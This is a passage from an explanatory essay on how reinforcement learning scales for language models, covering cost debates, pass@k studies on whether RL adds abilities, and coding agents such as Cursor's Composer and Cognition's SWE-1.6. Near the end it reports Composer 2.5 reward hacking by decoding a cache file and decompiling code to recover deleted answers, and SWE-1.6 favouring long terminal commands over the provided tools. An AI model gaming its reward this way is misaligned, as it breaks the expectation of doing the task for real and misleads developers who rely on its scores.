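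Better methods could also make RL more productive. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a small part of the budget, and developers have since improved their algorithms and built more varied training tasks. Epoch AI pointed to a study in which a newer method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO over the same increase in computing. If OpenAI's gains from each increase in RL computing doubled, RL would do as well as extra computing per answer in Ord's comparison. The same improvement would then take a 100-fold increase in RL computing instead of a 10,000-fold increase.

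Finally, the price of any fixed level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. According to the reply, benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be less reliable elsewhere.

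Falling prices help users, but they don't contradict Ord's argument about the most capable models. A developer who wants to be the first to reach a new level of ability has to pay the initial price, then pay again for the next level.

### Slopes and ceilings

The study that Epoch AI cited is the most extensive published measurement of how RL for reasoning improves with computing. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. They found that the pass rate R on unseen problems of the same kind followed an S-shaped curve:

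$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here C is the computing spent on RL, $R_0$ is the initial pass rate, A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing that achieves half the possible gain. The exponent B determines how steep the curve is. For their best method, B was about 2, which gives the following:

| Computing | Share of the possible gain |
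|---|---|
| Half of $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 20% |
| $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 50% |
| Twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 80% |
| Ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 99% |

A fourfold increase in compute takes the model from 20% to 80% of the possible gain. RL can therefore improve a model much faster than OpenAI's charts suggest, although these percentages aren't directly comparable with Ord's 20% and 80%, which are exam scores. The improvement can also stop suddenly. A developer that has already used ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ gains almost nothing from using more compute on the same run.

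To improve the model further, the developer has to raise the ceiling. One way is to reduce rounding differences between the software that writes solutions and the software that updates the weights. These differences make the two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. In one comparison, doing the last part of the calculation more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write solutions of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised the ceiling, though it slowed early progress.

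A larger model helped too. Llama-4 Scout, with 17 billion active parameters, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. An apparent saving in RL can therefore come partly from money the developer spent on pretraining.

These curves come from training a fixed model repeatedly on a fixed set of problems. OpenAI's smooth improvement over four tenfold increases may have involved new problems, longer answers and better methods. If so, each change could have raised the limit on performance before the model reached it, and the straight line in OpenAI's chart would combine several S-shaped curves. The future slope would then depend on how easily developers can find more such changes, which neither Ord nor Epoch AI can determine from the chart.

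Khatri and colleagues could predict the result of a 100,000-hour run from its first 50,000 hours, while Ord's comparison with the GPT models extrapolates over a factor of a million. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed theoretically that a straight line and an S-shaped curve can both approximate the same training process over a limited range, which is a reason for caution about extrapolating beyond it. In their experiments, how accurately they could forecast later training varied with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

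They also found that improving a model's mathematics doesn't reliably improve its other skills. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved in mathematics, but on many other tests one got better and the other got worse. The cost per point gained on AIME is therefore a poor guide to the cost of making a model more capable in general.

The measurements made since Ord's article support Epoch AI's view of how much the method matters, and also Ord's view that a given kind of RL eventually yields diminishing returns. They don't confirm the figure of 10,000 or provide another that applies to all models.

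### How much RL is worth buying?

The disagreement between Ord and Epoch AI affects how a developer should divide its training budget. On Ord's estimates, a model gains as much from 100 times as much pretraining as from a million times as much RL. Two tenfold increases in pretraining are worth six in RL, so each one is worth three times as much. If the gains really follow straight lines on a logarithmic scale, they are proportional to

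$$3\log P + \log R,$$

where P is the spending on pretraining and R the spending on RL. An extra dollar raises a small budget by a larger percentage than a big one. RL is therefore the better purchase until R reaches a third of P, and for any fixed total, that is the best split. If better methods double the slope for RL, the best ratio rises to two thirds.

This rough calculation relies on Ord's guess about pretraining and on exam scores, and it assumes that a developer can still find useful text to pretrain on. But it shows that even Ord's pessimistic ratios justify spending much more on RL than DeepSeek spent on R1. Under the same ratios, a company that already spends as much on RL as on pretraining should put its next dollar into pretraining.

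### When RL was cheap

Published and estimated shares suggest that companies reached the end of cheap RL at different times:

| Model | Computing after pretraining, as a share of pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 0.2% | DeepSeek's figures |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 5.5% | DeepSeek's figures |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Under 5% | Analysts' estimate |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | About 100% | xAI's chart |
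| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Over 10% | DeepSeek's statement |
| Qwen models (January 2026) | About 5% | Analysts' estimate |

The estimates for Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen come from *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an article by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. The V3.2 figure, from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), includes RL on agentic tasks and human preferences as well as reasoning. The Grok 4 figure covers only RL.

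In late 2024 and early 2025, developers spent little on RL, both in total and relative to the gains. DeepSeek roughly doubled its AIME score by spending about 5% on top of the cost of its base model. R1 cost about $5.9 million in all, and about 90% of that went to passive pretraining. This evidence supports the claim that RL was the cheapest next step for a developer that already had a good base model, but not the claim that RL could have replaced pretraining.

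OpenAI may have relied on training after pretraining for longer than anyone else. Kourabi and Patel believe that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all use GPT-4o's base model, which would mean that about 18 months of progress came from this later training. They add that Google, Anthropic and xAI made significant gains from more pretraining over the same period, so RL was not the only effective way to improve models.

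Adding more RL probably remained cheap for most developers during 2025, although total spending on it was rising quickly. If the chart is accurate, RL had become a major expense for xAI by July, and another tenfold increase in RL would have multiplied the total cost of training by 5.5. DeepSeek was still well below that level in December, and had named too little post-training compute as one reason open models were falling behind the best commercial ones.

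We can't tell from the improvement of models in 2026 alone whether RL is still cheap, because scores don't separate spending on RL from spending on pretraining or longer answers. Early gains were nearly free because RL budgets started small. Once a developer spends as much on RL as on pretraining, it needs training methods whose performance rises faster with compute or levels off higher, like those Khatri and colleagues found.

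Developers who refused to train agents could still get the early gains. DeepSeek trained Speciale, an experimental version of V3.2, only on reasoning data and reduced the penalty for long answers during RL. Speciale matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro in reasoning and reached gold-medal level in the 2025 international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. At the end of 2025, a company that built only tools could still have achieved that improvement, as long as its users were willing to pay for the longer answers.

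## Does reinforcement learning add new abilities or bring out existing ones?

RL may have cost DeepSeek so little because its base model could already solve many of the problems occasionally, and RL only had to make those successes common. In that case, most of the ability came from passive training, and a developer couldn't save money by pretraining less and doing more RL. Premise 3, that a system's own attempts produce data a passive learner cannot get, would also lose much of its support from language models. If RL instead teaches models to solve problems the base model could not solve at all, then part of the ability comes from RL, and more RL might keep producing new abilities after useful human data run out.

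In a reply to Gwern's essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak credited passive training for models' abilities. He accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, but expects tools and agents to specialise in different work. He thinks it is hard to find a better way to turn computing into intelligence than training a very large model to predict static data. He compared GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, to a forklift with a light adapter. The forklift is the pretrained next-token predictor, which used 99.9% of the computing, and the adapter is the later training that made it a useful chatbot.

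That percentage probably no longer holds for companies such as xAI, and a training stage's share of the computing doesn't measure how much it contributes to a model's ability. Researchers have tried to measure ability more directly by giving base models many attempts at the same problem.

### Many attempts at one problem

A single attempt can't distinguish a model that is unable to solve a problem from one that seldom solves it. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After RL, the model solves the first problem 90% of the time and the second one never. Their average pass@k scores are:

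| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

RL made the model far more accurate on the first attempt but halved the number of problems it can solve at all. If RL had taught the model to solve a problem that the base model couldn't, it would keep outperforming the base model on that problem however many attempts both were allowed.

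RL can make a model stop solving a problem like the second one because most groups of attempts at it contain no success to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on other problems makes the model's solutions more alike, so the rare approach that solves this one can disappear.

To estimate pass@k, researchers usually collect n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. The chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include a correct one is

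$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If one attempt in four is correct, for example, pass@2 is $1 - 3/6$, or 50%.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL in three subjects:

| Subject | Models before RL | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AMC23, AIME24 |
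| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The models had up to 128 attempts at each problem on most of the mathematics tests and up to 1,024 on AIME24 and AMC23. The RL-trained models did better with a single attempt. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the models without RL caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

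Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves on competition mathematics and followed its scores on 821 problems outside the training set:

| Steps of RL | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Comparing which problems the models solved also suggests that RL mostly brings out existing abilities. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME24. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one batch of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved one that the original model missed, but missed four that the original solved. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved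 all of them within 64 attempts.

RL can be worth a lot of money even if, as Yue and colleagues' result suggests, it brings out existing abilities rather than adding new ones. A model with a pass rate of 2% needs an average of 50 attempts to get each question right, and a person or program has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. If RL raises the pass rate to 50%, the model needs an average of two attempts.

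### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once. Models don't guess like this, but a base model's success when it gets many attempts may still be partly luck.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer were right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with an RL-trained version of it and had a separate 8-billion-parameter language model check each solution several times. When only the answer counted, the base model caught up with the RL-trained model given enough attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning counted too, the RL-trained model stayed ahead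 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every number of attempts up to 1,024. The base model can't have memorised the 2025 problems, because they appeared after its training data ended.

RL made little difference on two easier tests, because the base model already solved most of the problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts. RL made no difference on Minerva, which contains many physics problems, whereas the RL training had used only math problems with whole-number answers.

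Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, and the model reasons soundly in 20% of its attempts. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the model's average score is 0.26. GRPO subtracts this average from each score, so a sound solution gets +0.64 on average and a flawed one gets −0.16. Sound reasoning therefore becomes more common, even though only the answers are graded. But the model must already reason soundly some of the time, so the theory explains how RL amplifies an ability and doesn't show that RL creates one.

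The two groups disagree about how often base models succeed by luck. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems themselves and found that the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems on GSM8K and 5 of 6 on AIME24. These are small samples from a smaller model than the one Wen and colleagues tested. But Wen and colleagues relied on a fallible judge, which may favour the tidier style of RL-trained models. Base models also caught up on programming problems, where a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck, so guessing can't explain all of what Yue and colleagues found.

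### Problems at the edge of a model's ability

Nobody outside the companies that train them knows exactly what text most models learned from, so it is hard to say whether an ability is new. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Xiang Yue (not the Yang Yue who led the earlier study) avoided this problem by creating all the training data themselves (2025). They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on word problems requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained them with RL on problems of various lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

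On problems of the lengths seen in pretraining, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, the same pattern Yang Yue's group found. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the training problems were slightly too hard for the base model (11 to 14 operations). The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. RL on problems that were much too easy or much too hard didn't work as well.

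In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the story around the arithmetic, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. When simple problems about the new setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model couldn't learn to solve long ones through RL. At 1%, it could, even when the problems had 20 operations. RL was combining steps the model had learned in passive training. With the same total compute, passive training on borderline problems followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

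*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in a much larger model. During RL on a base model with a trillion parameters, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. So RL first widened the range of problems the model could solve and then made it more reliable within that range. A base model with about a tenth as many parameters reached 72% on AIME 2024 after 5,200 steps, whereas the larger one reached 89% after 3,600. The performance RL could reach depended heavily on the pretrained model.

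Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to push past the limit in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. A model learns nothing from a problem during RL if all its attempts fail, so they first sampled 256 attempts at each problem to find the ones where this happened. They then trained the model to imitate a teacher model's solutions to a few problems it had solved rarely or never. Next, they used ordinary RL on problems chosen to suit the model's new level. They repeated this three times, with only 20 to 43 teacher solutions per round.

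The curriculum raised pass@256, the share of problems a model solves within 256 attempts, by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models and three mathematics tests. Ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases, a starting model had failed to solve a test problem within 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models succeeded in 226 of those cases, but they failed in 38 where they had succeeded before.

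This is strong evidence that training which includes RL can expand the range of problems a model can solve, but weaker evidence that the model's own experience was responsible, because Cai and colleagues don't separate the effect of RL from that of the teacher's solutions. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One model solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt, although Wen and colleagues had relied on the same model to judge solutions to them. Something other than its mathematical ability may have lowered its score, such as reaching a length limit before it could answer.

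RL may also work better with more informative rewards. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reasoning task on which pass-or-fail rewards left a model's success rate at about 10%. Rewarding each correct step raised the rate to over 90%, and some of the model's solutions combined steps differently from the reference solutions. This suggests that pass-or-fail rewards cause part of the limit.

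### Finishing in time

Models run out of tokens often enough to distort many comparisons. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 RL-trained models with the reasoning models they started from and divided each change in score into three parts. Finishing is the part that comes from answering before the token limit. Reliability is the part that comes from being right more often once finished. Reach is the part that comes from solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus any problems lost in the same way.

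On physics problems, at the token limits used in training, the models improved by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Reliability accounted for 2.6 points, finishing for 1.7 and reach for only 0.3. Reach never contributed more than 2.1 points for any model on any of the four problem sets. One of the 20 models, ProRL v2, had unusually long RL training, and its entire gain in physics came from finishing.

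Yang also examined 121 cases in which only the RL-trained model had solved a physics problem. With 56 more attempts, the starting model solved 87 of them. In another 22, the difference disappeared when Yang generated the answers again, and in 9 the models differed only in how they had written the answer. That left 3 in which only the RL-trained model had got the physics right.

These models had less to gain from RL than a raw base model would, because they could already reason at length before the RL began. Many had learned to do so by imitating a stronger model. Yang's results show that further RL added little to what such models could solve, but not how much RL had contributed to the stronger models that many of them imitated.

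### When is an ability new?

No number of failures proves that a model can't solve a problem. Cai and colleagues calculate that even after 256 failures in a row, the pass rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. A model could also produce any solution by chance, given an astronomical number of attempts.

This matters most for long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises its reliability to 99% per step, it will complete the task 37% of the time. The model hasn't learned any new step, but it can now do a task that the base model would be unlikely to complete even once in 1,024 attempts. Zhang and colleagues' longer word problems are probably an example.

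The argument about cost depends less on whether we call this a new ability than on what else would have produced it. Sampling 38,000 attempts for every task would be far too expensive, so RL is worth paying for here. But RL only works here because passive training had already raised the success rate on each step to 90%. Both stages were necessary, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit between them.

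### Agents that look things up

Yue and colleagues suggested that RL might escape the base model's limits if the model could interact with an environment over several turns. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with a measure called PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of tool use. T matters because some questions require more than one search. For example, an agent has to find out who directed a film before it can search for the director's nationality, so extra attempts don't help if each allows only one search.

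The agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that could search a small set of paragraphs. Zhai and colleagues trained one copy by SFT on 200 expert examples, which they built from the data set's notes on where each answer could be found. They trained another copy by RL on its own attempts at the same 200 questions. Neither copy trained on mathematics. The table shows how many questions, out of 100 of each kind, each version solved at least once in 64 attempts. Each attempt at a search question allowed up to five rounds of searching.

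| Type of question | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| A second search that depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

In the hardest category, the agent gained five solvable questions and lost one after RL, whereas it gained three and lost seven after SFT. The RL-trained agent did slightly worse than the original on single attempts, at 33.5% against 36.3%, and moved ahead only after about four attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite in mathematics.

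Too few questions changed to establish that RL expanded what the agent could do. If each of the six that changed had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 22% of the time. The difference between RL and SFT is more convincing. Among the hardest questions, the RL agent solved nine that the SFT agent missed, and the SFT agent solved one that the RL agent missed. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. But the experts' examples all came from one recipe. The SFT agent tried about 15 different sequences of searches per question, compared with 40 before training, and more varied examples might have narrowed its searches less.

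Zhai and colleagues also found that the RL-trained agent, like the original, gained almost nothing from more than two rounds of searching, so it hadn't learned to use longer chains of searches. Its wording differed from the original model's mostly in its reasoning about what it had found, and less in its searches. They conclude that RL made the agent favour those of its existing strategies that more often led to a correct answer. Their result is therefore compatible with Barak's view, despite their claim that RL expanded the agent's abilities.

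Training the agent to search with RL neither improved nor harmed its ability to solve mathematics problems, which were outside its training data. RL on coding may affect other skills differently.

### Go and formal proofs

The clearest evidence that experience can add abilities comes from outside ordinary language models. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by self-play from random moves and used no human games, so its skill can't have come from passive training. AlphaProof started with human proofs but went on to generate about a thousand times as many.

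Both programs could generate millions of games or proofs without a person judging them, because the rules of Go determine who won and a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Most work has no such check, and even software tests can miss errors that a proof checker would catch.

AlphaGo Zero also explored many possible continuations before each move, which let it find better moves than its network would choose unaided. It then trained the network to choose the moves the search favoured, and the improved network made the next search better. Ordinary RL on a language model has no equivalent step, because it can only reinforce the best of what the model already writes.

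Self-play gave AlphaGo Zero an opponent at its own level throughout training, whereas AlphaProof needed a large supply of statements to prove, including some easy enough for it to prove early on.

A Go player has at most 361 places to put a stone, whereas a language model may have 100,000 tokens to choose from. Two moves in Go allow about 130,000 sequences, and two tokens allow 10 billion. Yue and colleagues argue that a language model therefore can't start from random behaviour as AlphaGo Zero did. It needs pretraining to make sensible text likely, but pretraining also keeps it close to what it can already do, because most text very different from its usual output is nonsense and earns no reward.

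These cases support premise 3 much more strongly than the experiments on language models do, but only for work that a program can check reliably. They give little support to premise 5, which says that half-measures cannot secure the same gains. AlphaProof acts only on a proof checker, and people can read the proof and decide what to do with it, so a company that builds only tools could use the same method.

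In 2026, AI produced mathematics that no human data contained. In May, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, work with Anthropic's model Fable had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. The companies haven't published enough to show how much pretraining, RL and the computing used on each problem contributed to these results.

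## What do coding agents show?

Coding is the field most favourable to agentic training. A developer can copy a code repository thousands of times, let an agent damage some of the copies, and delete them. Tests can grade the agent's work without a person reading it. Nobody can do this with a hospital or a sales campaign. Cursor, the company behind much of the public evidence, reports that each of its clusters can start more than 500 separate virtual computers a second, and that it can freeze one halfway through a task and copy it, including its memory (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

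Passive training also prepares models unusually well for coding. Public repositories contain finished programs and records of people reporting, discussing and fixing bugs. A model trained on these records can repair some bugs before RL begins, so RL has successes to reinforce. If agentic RL were expensive even for coding, it would probably be expensive everywhere, but its success in coding is weaker evidence about work that is harder to learn from examples or to check.

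### From bug report to weight update

Suppose someone files a bug report because a company's monthly accounts leave out 29 February. The developer puts a copy of the repository on a virtual computer and gives the agent the bug report, along with tools for reading and editing files and running commands.

The agent searches the code for "February" and finds a file that gives the month 28 days. It runs the existing tests, which all pass because none of them covers a leap year, so it writes a short script that reproduces the fault. It corrects the file and runs the script again, but the fault remains because a second file has its own copy of the number. The agent corrects that one too, sees the script succeed and stops.

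A grading program then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. One checks that 29 February appears in a leap year, and it would have failed before the repair. The others passed before the repair and must still pass, so they catch an agent that gave February 29 days in every year.

If x is the task, $a_i$ the agent's i-th action and $y_i$ what came back, the model chooses each action with probability

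$$\pi_\theta(a_i \mid x, a_1, y_1, \dots, a_{i-1}, y_{i-1}).$$

Everything the agent has done and seen can therefore influence what it does next. As in GRPO, several copies of the agent attempt the same task, and training changes the model's weights to raise

$$\sum_{j} (R_j - \bar{R}) \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_{j,i} \mid \text{everything before it in rollout } j),$$

where $R_j$ is the score of rollout j and $\bar{R}$ the average. The developer then moves on to another task. When Cursor trained Composer 2, it never used the same task twice.

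DeepSeek divided each score's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, and Cursor doesn't. This matters for agents like Composer, whose score includes small adjustments for things like coding style and wasted effort. Of eight correct repairs, four might score 1.00 and four 0.99. Dividing by the standard deviation would turn their differences from the average into +1 and −1, as if half the repairs had failed. Without the division, the differences stay at +0.005 and −0.005.

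Long tasks are also difficult because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. When Composer reaches the limit, it writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. The final score applies to the summaries as well as the actions, so the model learns to write summaries that help it finish the task.

### Twenty times as much reinforcement learning

In February 2026, Cursor released Composer 1.5, which was built from the same pretrained model as Composer 1 but with 20 times as much RL. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), post-training used more compute than pretraining. The model improved most on difficult tasks, and Cursor concluded that RL for coding can be scaled up further with predictable results.

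The later technical report gives scores for both models. CursorBench consists of tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's engineers. Its instructions are short and often vague. A typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the better-known SWE-bench tests, where models try to fix reported bugs in public repositories.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
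|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0% | 56.9% | 40.0% |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2% | 65.9% | 47.9% |
| Kimi K2.5, in Cursor's software | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

The extra RL raised Composer's scores by 6 to 9 percentage points. Cursor hasn't published what it cost, but its two statements allow a rough estimate of the computing used. If nearly all the later training was RL and "20 times" refers to computing, Composer 1's RL used at least 5% as much computing as pretraining and Composer 1.5's at least 100%, so the total roughly doubled. According to Ord's arithmetic, this is the stage at which more RL starts to add substantially to the total.

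The gain looks less impressive when compared with Kimi K2.5, in the third row of the table. This open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI scored about as well as Composer 1.5 on both public tests without any training by Cursor. Composer 1.5 was well ahead only on CursorBench, where the tasks resemble those it had trained on.

Cursor also ran Kimi in a harness that Kimi hadn't trained with. A harness is the program that gives a model its tools and instructions and passes its commands to the computer. Moonshot reports 73.0% for Kimi on SWE-bench Multilingual in its own setup, about 8 points more than Cursor measured. Composer trains in the harness that Cursor's customers use, so RL partly teaches it to use those particular tools. This skill has commercial value, but it isn't the general ability that the argument for agentic training is about.

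### Why Cursor went back to predicting text

Cursor switched to Kimi K2.5 as the starting point for Composer 2, released in March. Before any RL, Cursor continued pretraining the model on a large collection of text, mostly code.

To test whether this passive stage was worthwhile, Cursor gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by a little SFT and the same RL training. The copies that had become better at predicting Cursor's own code earned higher rewards after the same number of RL steps. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush summarises the result by saying that better basic knowledge reliably produces a better agent.

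This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that RL builds on steps a model has already learned passively. It also makes it harder to say which kind of training is cheaper, because money spent on one raises the return on the other. The experiment doesn't show the best way to divide spending between the two. The copies with more pretraining used more computing in total, and Cursor didn't report giving another copy the same amount of extra computing for RL.

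Cursor also examined whether RL brings out existing abilities or adds new ones. On tasks Composer 2 hadn't trained on, both its average score and its best score over several attempts rose during RL. Cursor takes this as a sign that the model was finding correct solutions it couldn't find before. But the best score can also rise on tasks the model could already sometimes solve. If RL raises the pass rate on a task from 2% to 20%, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 15% to 83%. The base models that Yue and colleagues studied often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to match their RL-trained versions. Cursor's result does show that RL on real coding tasks needn't make a model's solutions so alike that repeated attempts become less useful.

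In Cursor's measurements, Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi on CursorBench and 14 points higher on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it barely beat the score Moonshot reports for Kimi. Composer 2 also improved on Composer 1.5, but Cursor changed the starting model, the passive training and the RL at once, so the gain can't be credited to any one of them.

### Where Composer's computing went

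After users discovered that Composer 2 was based on Kimi, Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base (quoted in The Indian Express, *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks*, 2026). Composer 2.5 followed in May and starts from the same version of Kimi. Cursor says 85% of the computing behind it went into "additional training and RL".

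The 85% includes both RL and continued pretraining, and Cursor hasn't said how it was divided between them. If most of it was RL, Composer 2.5 is the clearest public example of a model trained mainly by acting. If half was continued pretraining, passive training of all kinds still made up most of the total.

The two figures do allow a comparison between the versions, provided that Cursor counted Kimi's computing in the same way both times:

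| | Share from Kimi's base | Cursor's own training, relative to the base |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | about 25% | 3 times |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 5.7 times |

Cursor's own training therefore grew by a factor of about 1.9. Scores rose from 61.7% to 69.3% on Terminal-Bench and from 73.7% to 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual. Composer 1.5 had needed 20 times as much RL for gains of similar size. Better methods probably explain much of the difference, as Epoch AI argued in its reply to Ord. A stronger base model and more passive training may also explain some of it.

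One of the new methods produced tasks, and Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as its predecessor. For some of these, an agent removes a feature from a working program and leaves the rest intact, and Composer has to rebuild the feature. Tests for the feature already exist, so nobody has to write a grader.

Composer sometimes found the answer instead of working it out. Cursor describes one case in which it decoded a leftover cache file to recover the definition of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing programming interface. Both are reward hacking, in which a model earns its score without doing what the developer wanted. Reward hacking makes the reward less informative, and Cursor had to use other programs to monitor the training for it.

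When it was released, Composer 2.5 was close to the best general models on some tests and well behind on others. It scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench, against 69.4% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 82.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a harder version of CursorBench, it beat both rivals at their default settings and lost narrowly to both at their highest. Its developer therefore came close to the leading labs in one field without pretraining its own model. But Moonshot had already paid for the base model, so this is evidence about the cost of adding capability once somebody has paid for pretraining.

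### A hundred times more, and some bad habits

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, also kept the pretrained model the same when it built SWE-1.6, the successor to SWE-1.5 (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*). Cognition had refined its RL method and could now use about a hundred times as much computing power. An unfinished version of SWE-1.6 scored "11% higher" than SWE-1.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks than SWE-bench Verified.

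Cognition doesn't say whether this means percentage points or a relative gain. If SWE-1.5 had scored 40%, the new score could be 51% or 44.4%. Each tenfold increase in computing would then have added about 5.5 points on the first reading, but only about 2 on the second. Both figures could be too low, since the run was still going and may not have used the full hundredfold. Cognition had also improved the method and added many more environments, so neither figure measures the effect of computing alone.

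More RL made the agent better at the graded task but also, in some ways, more tiresome to use. It checked its work excessively, sometimes reasoned in circles and took more turns to finish. It also learned to search with long terminal commands instead of the simpler tools Cognition had provided, because the commands were faster. Users then had to approve a command every 10 to 20 seconds. The benchmark doesn't penalise any of this, and the reward didn't penalise it enough.

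Baronio and colleagues also explain how they divide their chips between two jobs that run at the same time. Some chips generate rollouts and others update the weights. If generating is slower, the second group sits idle, and if updating is slower, finished rollouts pile up. Let r be the number of new tokens the agent reads for each token it writes, $s_{\text{gen}}$ the number of tokens a chip can write per second and $s_{\text{train}}$ the number it can train on. The two jobs keep pace when

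$$\frac{\text{chips for training}}{\text{chips for generating}} = (1+r)\,\frac{s_{\text{gen}}}{s_{\text{train}}}.$$

If an agent reads three tokens for each one it writes, and a chip trains eight times as fast as it writes, the ratio of training time to writing time is 4/8. Two thirds of the chips then only produce attempts. In passive training, all of them could train the model because the text already exists.

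Engineering can reduce the cost of agentic RL. Training steps for SWE-1.6 ran six times as fast as three months earlier, partly because Cognition used less precise arithmetic to generate rollouts, which made rollout generation two to three times as fast. Cost estimates can therefore be out of date within months.

### Does practice at coding help elsewhere?

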